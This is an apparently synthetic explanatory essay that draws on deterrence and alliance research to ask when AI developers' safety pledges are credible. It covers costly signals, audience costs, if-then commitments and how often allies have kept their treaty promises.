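# Making AI safety commitments credible: lessons from alliance and deterrence research

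## Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some threats between states deter and others do not, and why governments sometimes fight wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have promised to test those models for dangerous abilities and to hold back, or stop developing, any they cannot make safe. Several of these promises have grown weaker as keeping them required more sacrifice, a problem governments have long had with one another.

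*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future. A commitment is credible if the other side believes the promiser will keep it. Game theorists use a stricter standard, which requires that the other side believe the pledge because keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. The stricter standard is more useful for judging a company's safety pledge, because belief alone can be mistaken.

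### The commitment problem

A promise can be sincere when it is made and still be against the promiser's interest to keep later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and economists call it time inconsistency. In the textbook case, a rising state promises a neighbour that it will not exploit its strength once the neighbour is the weaker of the two. Both governments would prefer a settlement to a war. But the rising state cannot bind the government it will have in ten years, so the neighbour may choose to fight while it still has a chance of winning. In the 1990s, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, made this one of the main rational explanations for war.

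Unlike a bluff, a commitment problem doesn't require anyone to lie. Good evidence of the promiser's intentions will settle doubts about what it wants now, but does little to settle doubts about what it will want later. To address those, the promiser has to make breaking the promise impossible or harmful to itself.

Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt that a promiser will keep its word later. First, power may shift, so that a penalty that looks heavy today looks trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, the promiser's aims, which they call its type, may change as new people take office and existing leaders change their minds. Both problems apply to a company's promise about a model it has not yet built. The dangerous ability that triggers the promise often comes with abilities that make the model unusually valuable, and the executives and shareholders who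 then decide whether to honor the promise may not be the ones who made it.

### When keeping a promise pays

Whether a promiser without scruples keeps its word comes down to a comparison. It keeps the promise when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise.

The penalty is everything the promiser stands to lose if others find out, including money paid in fines, customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. Patell and Guest use a similar condition, in which a penalty reassures others only if it exceeds the gain that even an aggressive government would see in breaking its promise. Their condition leaves out the chance of detection, which also matters because a company that tests its models in private may reasonably hope that nobody notices a breach.

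As an invented example, suppose a developer has promised not to release a model with dangerous abilities until it has spent eight weeks on safeguards. Releasing immediately would bring in an extra $50 million a week, or $400 million over the eight weeks. Outsiders have a 60 percent chance of discovering a breach, and discovery would cost the company $1 billion. The expected penalty is 0.6 × $1 billion, or $600 million, which is more than the company would gain, so it waits.

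Now a rival releases a comparable model without waiting. Customers begin to sign with the rival, and each week of delay costs the developer $100 million. The gain from breaking the promise has doubled to $800 million, while the expected penalty is still $600 million. The developer therefore releases its model, even though its opinion of the danger and the text of its promise have not changed.

If the penalty is $1 billion, inspectors who raised the chance of detection to 90 percent would make the promise credible again, since the expected penalty would be $900 million. But if the rival's lead pushed the gain from breaking the promise to $1.2 billion, even certain detection would not be enough. The penalty may also shrink when a rival is ahead, because customers and regulators more readily excuse a company that is following a competitor.

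Waiting is expensive for real developers. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), made this point while objecting to US government limits on access to new models. He said developers have a few months after a release before competitors catch up and margins shrink, and every week of delay shortens that window.

The comparison leaves out conviction, which leads some executives to keep a promise even at a loss. But outsiders can seldom observe conviction directly, which is why researchers who study states have focused so much on what a government is willing to give up to be believed.

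### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that a sincere party finds worth the cost and an insincere one does not. Fearon described two kinds in 1997, tying hands and sinking costs. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) showed that these are two of four kinds, distinguished by whether the signaler bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on the signaler keeping its word.

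| | Same cost whatever the signaler does later | Cost depends on what the signaler does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Falls due later** | Installment cost | Tying hands |

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four to AI in their paper *Decoding Intentions*.

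Tying hands means raising the future penalty for breaking a promise, while a promiser who keeps it loses nothing. Fearon's military example was President Clinton's mobilization against Haiti. It was so large and public that backing down would have carried a heavy audience cost, which is the penalty observers impose on a leader who publicly goes back on his word. CSET's AI example is a public commitment to test and evaluate models.

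A sunk cost signal is a cost that a party takes on up front, whatever happens later, and that shows how much it cares. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil, it has spent the money whether or not it ever defends the ally. Quek cites Defense Department figures of $384 million for the special infrastructure needed to hold nuclear weapons at existing local airbases. For AI, CSET points to large investments in testbeds and other facilities for evaluating systems.

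Running the base afterwards is an installment cost, a future cost that comes due whatever the payer does later. Quek estimates it at about $260 million a year for a single NATO nuclear base, and adds the ongoing risk of accident or loss of control. CSET's AI examples are continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. Unlike with sunk costs, the payer may stop paying installments. Where that is a real possibility, Quek notes, the signal needs support from some form of tying hands, so a device meant to make one promise credible depends on a second promise.

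Reducible costs are costs paid up front that the payer can recover later by acting as promised. Fallout shelters are the clearest military case. They reduce the harm a war would do to the country that built them, which makes its threat to fight more believable. President Kennedy planned shelters during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, he evacuated military families from the base at Guantanamo, and a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties reached the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings engineers can inspect. This work is expensive at the start, but a developer can presumably earn back some of the money by later selling systems that customers can check.

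Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
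|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Among small costs, only reducible ones made threats more credible. Small costs of the other three kinds did no better than no cost at all, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted gesture reveals a lack of resolve. Threats with high installment costs were also not significantly more credible than costless ones, perhaps because people discount costs that come later.

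The advantage of reducible costs deserves some caution. Ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the "no cost" conditions, so the wording alone must have affected people's answers. Reducible costs started from the lowest of these ratings, and at high cost they were rated about the same as tying hands. The participants were also judging threats of war between imaginary countries, and promises of restraint may work differently.

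*Decoding Intentions* looked at two signals that AI companies had sent. OpenAI had published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and the company's precautions. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a comparable product. The paper rated Anthropic's delay the better signal and classed it as an installment cost, since the company was giving up future revenue that it did not expect to recoup. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said, according to NDTV, that an early version of Claude existed before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and that the company lost its market lead by holding it back. The comparison caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of the paper's authors, sat on its board. Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of tension between the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board ousted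 Altman that November, but he returned after employees revolted.

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, and gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare.

Patell and Guest give a reason why outsiders should infer little from such sacrifices about the next model. They consider a government that might one day use AI to dominate all others, and ask which costs would distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one. Sunk and installment costs do not, because the aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted in the meantime and will accept costs at least as high. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain from dominance. They see more promise in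 reducible costs, such as assets that a government places in escrow and gets back for as long as it keeps its word, though they concede that such schemes have almost no precedent and that the sums might still be too small. Their case is extreme. A company competing for market share has less to gain than a government seeking dominance, so it is easier to imagine an escrow or fine large enough to outweigh that gain.

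### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

AI developers set out most of their promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The basic unit of such a framework is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the precautions are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both. Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction, and in paraphrase the clause runs:

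> If a model's advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, we will deploy it only in ways that reliably stop determined attempts to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. Until we can do both, we will not deploy or keep the model.

The ability in the first half of the clause is the capability threshold. It serves as the trigger, because the promised action is due once a model has that ability. (Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire capability", a term unrelated to tripwire forces, the small garrisons that states post abroad to draw themselves into a war.) Part of the appeal is political, since people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can sign the same clause. The second group thinks it will require little of them beyond some testing.

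By September 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by early 2025. The early frameworks differed in how firmly they bound the companies. OpenAI's framework barred deployment of a model that still scored "high" on any tracked risk after safeguards, and barred further development of one that scored "critical". Anthropic's committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it a choice, and the framework did not yet specify which safeguards each threshold required.

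### How AI pledges differ from threats and alliances

Most of the research on states concerns promises to act, such as to fight if attacked or to defend an ally. A safety framework is mainly a promise to refrain, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such promises are systematically harder to believe. A government that means to fight can stake its reputation on a threat and expect to lose nothing, because it doesn't plan to back down. But to prove that it means no harm, a government usually has to give something up. Disarming, for instance, leaves it more exposed to third parties. Honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and dishonest ones can copy the weak signals that remain.

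Like the honest state, a developer that waits for safeguards suffers a loss even if it was never tempted to cheat, because customers go to its rivals. Yoder also notes that a rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so American observers in the early 2000s could learn little from China's cooperative conduct. A young AI company's caution is hard to interpret for the same reason.

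It is also harder to tell when an AI safety commitment applies than when a defence treaty does. When one country invades another, everyone can see it, including the victim's allies. Only tests can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the developer usually runs them. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they could produce a weapon. Since nobody can run that, developers rely on substitutes, most often sets of questions about chemistry and biology. The results depend on how hard the testers try. A model may seem harmless because they prompted it badly, or dangerous because it had memorized similar questions. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with the developer acting once tests suggest that the threshold is near. Outside testers can help, and the UK's AI Safety Institute was already examining companies'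 safeguards in 2024, but they depend largely on the access that developers grant. A developer can therefore influence its own chance of detection in the calculation above. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the labs' voluntary arrangements for sharing information with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more burdensome.

A developer can also usually rewrite its voluntary safety framework alone, whereas a government that wants different treaty terms must negotiate them with its partner or withdraw openly. Suppose that the developer in the example announces a revised policy that allows immediate release, instead of breaking its promise in secret. Detection is certain, but an open revision angers people less than a concealed breach, so the penalty is perhaps $300 million. That is less than the $400 million the company stood to gain before any rival had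 moved, so even in calm conditions the promise deterred only a secret violation. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused it of shedding a "veneer of safety".

Unlike states, companies have a government above them that can turn their promises into law. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary if-then commitments would serve as prototypes for such regulation. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a formal model of threats between states, gives some idea of how valuable binding rules are. In the model, a state that can commit itself in advance, through a law or an automated procedure, needs only the smallest available costly action to convey its resolve. A state that can't must take an action costly enough to discourage imitators. Large audience costs work even better than advance commitment if a state can create them,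 but advance commitment works better if it can't. A state may also later repeal a law that binds it, whereas a company would need a legislature to do so.

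## What leaders pay for backing down in public

When no law enforces a promise, the main pressure to keep it comes from the people watching. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, used a mathematical model to show how their disapproval could decide a crisis between two states. Political scientists have debated ever since whether real audiences behave that way. The debate is directly relevant to AI developers, because their safety pledges mostly depend on people objecting when a pledge is broken.

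### Fearon's model of a crisis

Suppose two governments want the same piece of territory. Each knows how much it would suffer in a war but can only guess how much the other would. At any moment, either leader can attack, back down or escalate, for instance by repeating a demand in public or moving troops to the border. The crisis ends when one of them attacks or backs down. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, because the players hold out while their losses grow until one gives up.

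A leader who backs down loses the disputed territory, and that loss is the same on the first day as on the fiftieth. The audience cost is the additional penalty that voters, or whoever else can punish the leader, impose because he made a show of force and then retreated. It grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Snyder and Borghard (2011) insist on this narrow meaning in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. Anger about the territory is not an audience cost if voters would have been just as angry had the leader said nothing.

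Suppose, for illustration, that the audience cost grows by 2 points a week, and that war would be 6 points worse than conceding at once for a resolved government and 20 points worse for an unresolved one. After three weeks, the resolved government loses as much by retreating as by fighting, so from then on it is locked in and will fight. The unresolved government would not reach that point for ten weeks. Until then it would rather retreat than fight, and because retreating gets worse every week, it has good reason to give up early.

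Some unresolved governments will hang on anyway in the hope that the other side folds first, so the opponent learns only gradually. Say it starts out thinking the odds are even, and expects 40 percent of the remaining unresolved governments to give up each week. After one week without a retreat, the chance that it faces a resolved government is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63 percent.

The figure is 74 percent after two weeks and 82 percent after three. Private assurances of determination would have left it at 50 percent, because an unresolved government can give them just as easily.

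Public escalation can also create resolve that a leader lacked at the start. A leader who cares little about the disputed territory may escalate so far in public that backing down becomes worse for him than war. If both leaders do this before either has learned enough about the other, they end up in a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

Fearon's model predicts that once a crisis has begun, military strength and the interests at stake have no direct effect on who backs down, because both governments already considered what was publicly known about them when deciding to start it. The outcome depends instead on whose audience would punish a retreat more harshly. That side locks itself in sooner and is therefore less likely to back down, which Fearon thought would give democracies an advantage over dictatorships.

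*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying hands, of which the audience cost is the main example, with sinking costs. In the model, no leader bluffs by using either method and then backing down when challenged. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they incur no cost if the threat works. But they also run a greater risk of war, because if the opponent misjudges them, backing down would be worse for them than fighting.

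Real actions often combine the two. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens next and also makes victory more likely, which makes fighting more attractive. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating an expensive public gesture as proof of intent.

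### Broken threats and promises in surveys

Leaders choose which threats to make, so it is hard to tell from history what would have happened to a cautious leader who bluffed. In 2007 Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to avoid this problem with a survey experiment. American participants read about a country that invades its neighbor, and the US president either stays out or threatens to send troops and then doesn't. He also varied the invader's type of government, motives and strength, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one imagined crisis.

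The United States stays out of the war in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the empty threat. Participants disapproved more of the president who had made the threat. When Tomz asked why, 72 percent answered that the president had said one thing and done another.

In an experiment Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published in 2012, the penalty for backing down was much smaller when participants read that the president had done so because of new information. Other excuses seem to work too. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that retreat was in America's interest, and that even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

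These experiments concern threats to act, but leaders also break promises to hold back. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address of 1861 that he would not invade the Southern states, and by the end of June he was authorizing an attack in Virginia. In 2015, Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, compared the two kinds of broken word. They divided 2,226 people into six groups of about 370, using Tomz's story of an invasion:

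| What the president said at first | What the president then did | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | Stayed out | One |
| The United States will stay out | Sent troops ("backing in") | With and without new information |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out ("backing out") | With and without new information |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | One |

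The president lost support for breaking either commitment, but lost more for abandoning a threat than for entering a war after promising to stay out. Much of the disapproval came from worry that others would not believe future American promises. New information reduced both penalties, especially for broken threats, and participants even rewarded a president who cited it when abandoning a threat.

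A developer that promised to wait and then releases its model is backing in. If these results carry over, it can expect a milder reaction than a president who makes an empty threat, but claiming that the facts have changed will help it less. The evidence that people punish backing in is also weaker. Quek found in a 2017 experiment that people punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace, but Makito Takei and Philip Paolino could not reproduce that penalty when they repeated the comparison in 2023.

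A government that breaks a promise of restraint can also lose credibility with foreign audiences. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Some of them also read that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. This information reduced the share of people who expected to believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant, although Japan's average on a finer four-point scale did fall significantly, from 3.07 to 2.91. Learning about the broken commitment made no clear difference to people's willingness to work with either government.

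A survey experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, about a dispute between the United States and China, supports the view that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint more than a weak one does. The same may be true of the AI developer with the most capable model.

### What happened in real crises

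Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They picked the cases that seemed most favorable to the theory, but still found very little evidence of such costs.

Their clearest case is the Suez crisis. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. Three months later, Israel invaded Egypt by secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then gave both sides twelve hours to pull back from the canal and threatened to intervene if they refused. Nasser refused, and Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force. They stopped when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

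In the 1956 Suez crisis, Britain and France issued an explicit ultimatum and then retreated in full view of the public. Yet in a poll taken days later, 53 percent of Britons agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March. Most people in the two countries had not wanted a war over the canal, so the retreat gave them the policy they preferred. The hawks who complained about the retreat had wanted force even before the ultimatum.

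Jimmy Carter suffered politically for a weak response after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979. But by January 1980, months before he threatened to use force to free the hostages, 58 percent of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action. The public pushed him into the threat, and Snyder and Borghard argue that it later punished him for a policy it considered feeble and incompetent. By their account, he would have been in trouble even without the threat.

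The same problem affects President Clinton's 1994 mobilization against Haiti, which Fearon used as an example of tying hands. Only 31 percent of Americans supported an invasion, so if anything, Clinton had more to fear from voters if he invaded than if he backed down.

Another of Fearon's examples was President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Kennedy worried about looking weak at home, and told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. But his public warning in September had left his response open. It said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, observed in a private meeting that the administration had promised to act without saying how. The threat also did not affect Khrushchev in the way the model requires, because he paid little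 attention to American politics and seems not to have understood the pressure Kennedy was under.

Ordinary people, at least, appear to understand that leaders lose approval at home when they back down from a public threat. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to judge a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Participants expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. They expected nearly the same drop in a dictatorship (30.0 points) as in a democracy (27.1 points), so the study did not find the democratic advantage that Fearon predicted.

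The effect of audience costs is also hard to find in the historical record. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the datasets behind earlier support for it were full of disputes in which nobody had made a relevant threat. They built their own dataset of military threats and found that democracies' threats worked no better than other states'. The same year, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no sign that audience costs had mattered.

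Vagueness explains part of this. In earlier research on crises across the twentieth century, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually did not specify when, where or how they would respond, because they wanted to learn more about the opponent before deciding whether to fight. Afterwards they could claim that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a token gesture had fulfilled the threat, or that they would act later. They could also appeal to changed circumstances. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua once it realized that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter jets there.

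Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to see in the historical record because they work. A leader who expects a heavy penalty for bluffing doesn't bluff, and an opponent who knows this gives way early, perhaps before there is a crisis to study. Leaders will then back down mostly when the penalty for doing so is small. Kenneth Schultz, who developed this argument, concluded that the higher audience costs are, the less likely anyone is to observe them.

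The reply is sound as far as it goes, but as Snyder and Borghard point out, leaders do sometimes fail to carry out explicit threats, and the consequences can then be observed. At Suez there were hardly any. The surveys avoid the selection problem, but they tell people directly about a broken promise they might never have noticed in the news. The evidence suggests that people dislike inconsistency when it is pointed out to them, but that in practice they care more about whether they like the new policy.

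### Who watches an AI developer

Companies, like dictatorships, have no electorate, but Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of dictatorship can generate audience costs as large as a democracy's. A party committee or a group of generals can impose these costs if its members have a reason to punish the leader, can act together, and are visible enough for foreigners to take the threat seriously. These conditions are also useful for judging whether the people around an AI developer could punish it for backing down.

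Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, lists AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among the audiences for a developer's signals, and notes that the same signal may mean different things to each. Staff may see a delayed release as proof that the developer is principled, while a rival may see a chance to gain market share. Investors are also an audience for these signals.

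| Audience | What it can observe | How it can punish | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Test results, deadlines, internal arguments | Resign, protest, leak | They own shares, or think rivals would be worse |
| Customers | The released model and its documentation | Buy elsewhere | A broken promise to wait gets them a better model sooner |
| Investors | Accounts and plans; large investors may see more | Withhold money, press for new management, sue | They share in the profit from the breach |
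| Regulators | Whatever the law requires or the company volunteers | Fines, new rules, lost government contracts | They may lack powers, or want the model themselves |
| Rival labs | The released model, which they can test themselves | Publicize the breach, drop their own restraint | The breach gives them an excuse to do the same |

Staff come closest to meeting Weeks's conditions. They know whether the company ran its safety tests properly, they are difficult to replace, and they can organize quickly. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return, but in doing so they overturned the decision of the board meant to oversee him, so staff who can punish their leaders will not necessarily do so for backing down on safety.

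Customers and investors have more money at stake but less reason to object. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. Investors in a company that breaks a promise by releasing its model early are in much the same position, as are customers who were waiting for the model, unless the breach makes it less safe to use. The experiment on China and Japan suggests that even people who stop believing a promiser may continue to deal with it.

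Regulators can impose penalties that customers can't, but they see less than the company's staff do, and what they can demand to see depends on the law. Rivals are the best technical judges outside the company. Their most likely punishment is to stop restraining themselves, which hurts the developer only if it values their restraint, and also hurts everyone else.

These gaps matter because an audience gives outsiders a reason to trust a promise only if they expect that audience to notice and care if the promise is broken. Publishing a promise is not enough. Rosenstock argues that statements of ethical commitment carry information only if they reliably accompany ethical behavior, and a company's outside audiences often cannot tell whether they do.

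### Whether a safety pledge is costly to abandon

Some people who work on voluntary commitments think critics underrate these penalties. A reader of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, argued this in a comment defending the companies' safety policies. The reader said that a company that abandons its pledge looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees. It may face claims of deceptive advertising if it used the pledge to sell a product, and claims of misleading shareholders if its stock is publicly traded. It also has to undo the teams and procedures built around the pledge. The reader cited experience with other industries but gave no examples, so the argument depends on how plausible each of these penalties is.

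The surveys give some reason to expect that a developer that backs down will be accused of hypocrisy, since many of Tomz's participants objected to inconsistency itself. Judging by Suez, the accusation will come mainly from people who wanted restraint in the first place. If they are a small share of the developer's customers and investors, the company can put up with their anger. It can also try to avoid blame as statesmen do, by saying that the model has not quite crossed the capability threshold, that a lighter safeguard is good enough, or that the promised one will follow after release.

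A developer is likely to have its best excuse for going back on a safety promise when it is most tempted to do so. In the earlier invented example, a rival's release doubled the developer's gain from going ahead, while openly revising the promise would cost it perhaps $300 million. But the rival's release is also new information, and if it persuades half of the critics to forgive the developer, the penalty falls to $150 million just as the gain doubles. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones, would remove even that penalty, because the developer could release the model without breaking its word.

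Staff anger is a more serious threat, especially at a company that recruited people by promising to be careful. But this threat may work only once, because the employees who care most about a pledge are the most likely to resign when the company weakens it, and those who remain will probably resist less the next time.

Developers that back down from a safety commitment face a real but narrow legal risk. US law forbids companies to deceive their customers and shareholders, so a developer takes a risk if it advertises a safety test it has secretly stopped running. It takes much less risk if it openly announces a weaker policy, because from then on it no longer claims to follow the old one. Shareholders who sue must also generally show that the deception cost them money, which is difficult if the early release was profitable. In February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew its pledge to pause, which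 is the kind of change these laws do least to prevent.

Fear of lawsuits can even make pledges weaker. Company lawyers, like foreign ministers, have reason to prefer vague wording, because it is hard to prove that someone broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. A developer that wants others to believe its pledge has to accept more risk and state the threshold, the safeguard and the consequence precisely enough for a critic to show that the company broke it.

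Teams and procedures make it harder for a developer to back down even when nobody would disapprove. A developer whose safety team has its own budget and must sign off on each release has to overrule or reorganize that team before it can break its promise. That takes time, and the staff will notice. But the executives who created the team can usually dissolve it, so the obstacle is stronger where somebody outside management, such as an independent board, has to agree to the change.

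## How often allies keep their promises in war, and what breaks them

Surveys and past crises give some idea of how people react when a leader breaks his word, but not of how often leaders do so. Researchers can count how often governments keep alliance promises, because treaties record the promises in advance and they can then check what each ally did when war came. Since 1980, their estimates of alliance reliability, the share of alliance promises that governments keep when a war triggers them, have ranged from 23 percent to about 75 percent.

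### From treaty to score

Several of these estimates rest on ATOP, a dataset of military alliances that Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944*. The first version ended in 1944, and the current one runs to 2018. In ATOP, an alliance is a written agreement between at least two independent states that contains at least one of four promises: to help a partner in a military conflict, to stay neutral in one, not to fight each other, or to consult in a crisis that could lead to war.

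To find out whether governments kept these promises, researchers start with a list of wars between states and look for participants that belonged to an alliance at the time. They then read each treaty to see whether the war triggered the promised action. (International lawyers call such a trigger the *casus foederis*.) Some treaties cover only attacks by a particular country or in a particular region. If the war falls outside a treaty's terms, the allies owe nothing and the researchers leave the case out. If it falls within them, the researchers compare what the allies did with what they had promised. Each treaty that a war triggers counts as a separate case.

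Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment (FFI), quotes the scoring rules that the main studies share. In simplified form they are:

| What the ally had promised | Honored if the ally | Violated if the ally |
|---|---|---|
| To fight on its partner's side | Fought on that side | Stayed out, or fought against its partner |
| To stay neutral | Stayed neutral, or fought on its partner's side | Fought against its partner |
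| Not to attack its partner | Did not fight its partner | Fought against its partner |

Whether an ally broke its promise can depend on how the conditions that trigger the promise are read. The United States had limited its duties under SEATO, a Cold War defense pact for Southeast Asia, to communist attacks. It therefore owed Pakistan, a fellow member, nothing under SEATO when Pakistan and India went to war in 1971. But the United States had also signed a separate agreement with Pakistan in 1959, and its failure to fight counts as a violation of that agreement.

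### Why the estimates disagree

In one of the first counts, in 1980, Alan Ned Sabrosky found that states joined their allies in war 27 percent of the time. Randolph Siverson and Joel King arrived at 23 percent the same year. These figures were hard to reconcile with theory, because an alliance limits its members' freedom of action, and leaders would be unlikely to accept that in return for promises that fail three times out of four.

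Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared each ally's conduct with its exact promise and found that allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Counting only which allies joined a war makes them look less reliable, because many treaties applied only to certain enemies or regions, and many did not require anyone to fight. An ally that promised to stay neutral, and did, would be counted as having broken its promise.

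In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003, and the rate at which allies honored their commitments fell to 50 percent. They found that the rate dropped sharply after 1945. For defense pacts alone, the totals Storm reports imply that allies honored their commitments in about 36 of 59 cases before 1945 (61 percent) and 6 of 43 afterwards (14 percent). Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay had already found signs of this decline in an unpublished 2003 paper, which put the rate for 1816 to 1991 at 52 percent.

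Governments may have become less faithful to their alliances after 1945, but thirteen of the later cases are unusual. Seven involve the Arab League's defense pact, which Berkemeier and Fuhrmann score as violated every time, from the Suez war of 1956 to the Iraq war of 2003. Three concern the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which Hungary's most powerful ally was the attacker. In three more, newly independent African states did not fight for France when it clashed with Tunisia at Bizerte in 1961. Even without these thirteen cases, the rate of kept promises would rise only to about 20 percent, so they do not explain the whole decline.

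In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds use updated data and several sets of coding rules to reach a higher estimate, that allies honored about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. They also find that allies were less reliable after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with more than two members, but they attribute the low figure for those larger alliances to a few closely related cases.

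Chiba and his coauthors calculate reliability both for whole alliances and for individual allies. The results can differ because one absent member can make the whole alliance count as violated. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann scored the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their data on wars did not list New Zealand as a participant. A later version of the data does, which would change the score to honored. A large alliance can have a poor record even if nearly all its members are dependable. If seven allies each independently have a 90 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all seven do so is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent.

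| Study | Years | What it compared | Share honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Conduct with the exact promise | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Conduct with the promise, by type | 50% |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | About 200 years | Conduct with the promise, under several rules | About two-thirds |

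Two-thirds is probably the best single figure for the whole period, but it averages two very different eras, so it isn't a reliable guide to the next war.

### What changes between the signing and the war

Leeds argued in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that because alliances are burdensome, leaders mostly form those they expect to keep. She expected leaders to break an alliance mainly when doing so would harm them little, or when conditions had changed since they signed it.

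States fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Leeds analyzed data on these commitments and found that a change in a state's power, or in how it made policy, strongly predicted a broken promise.

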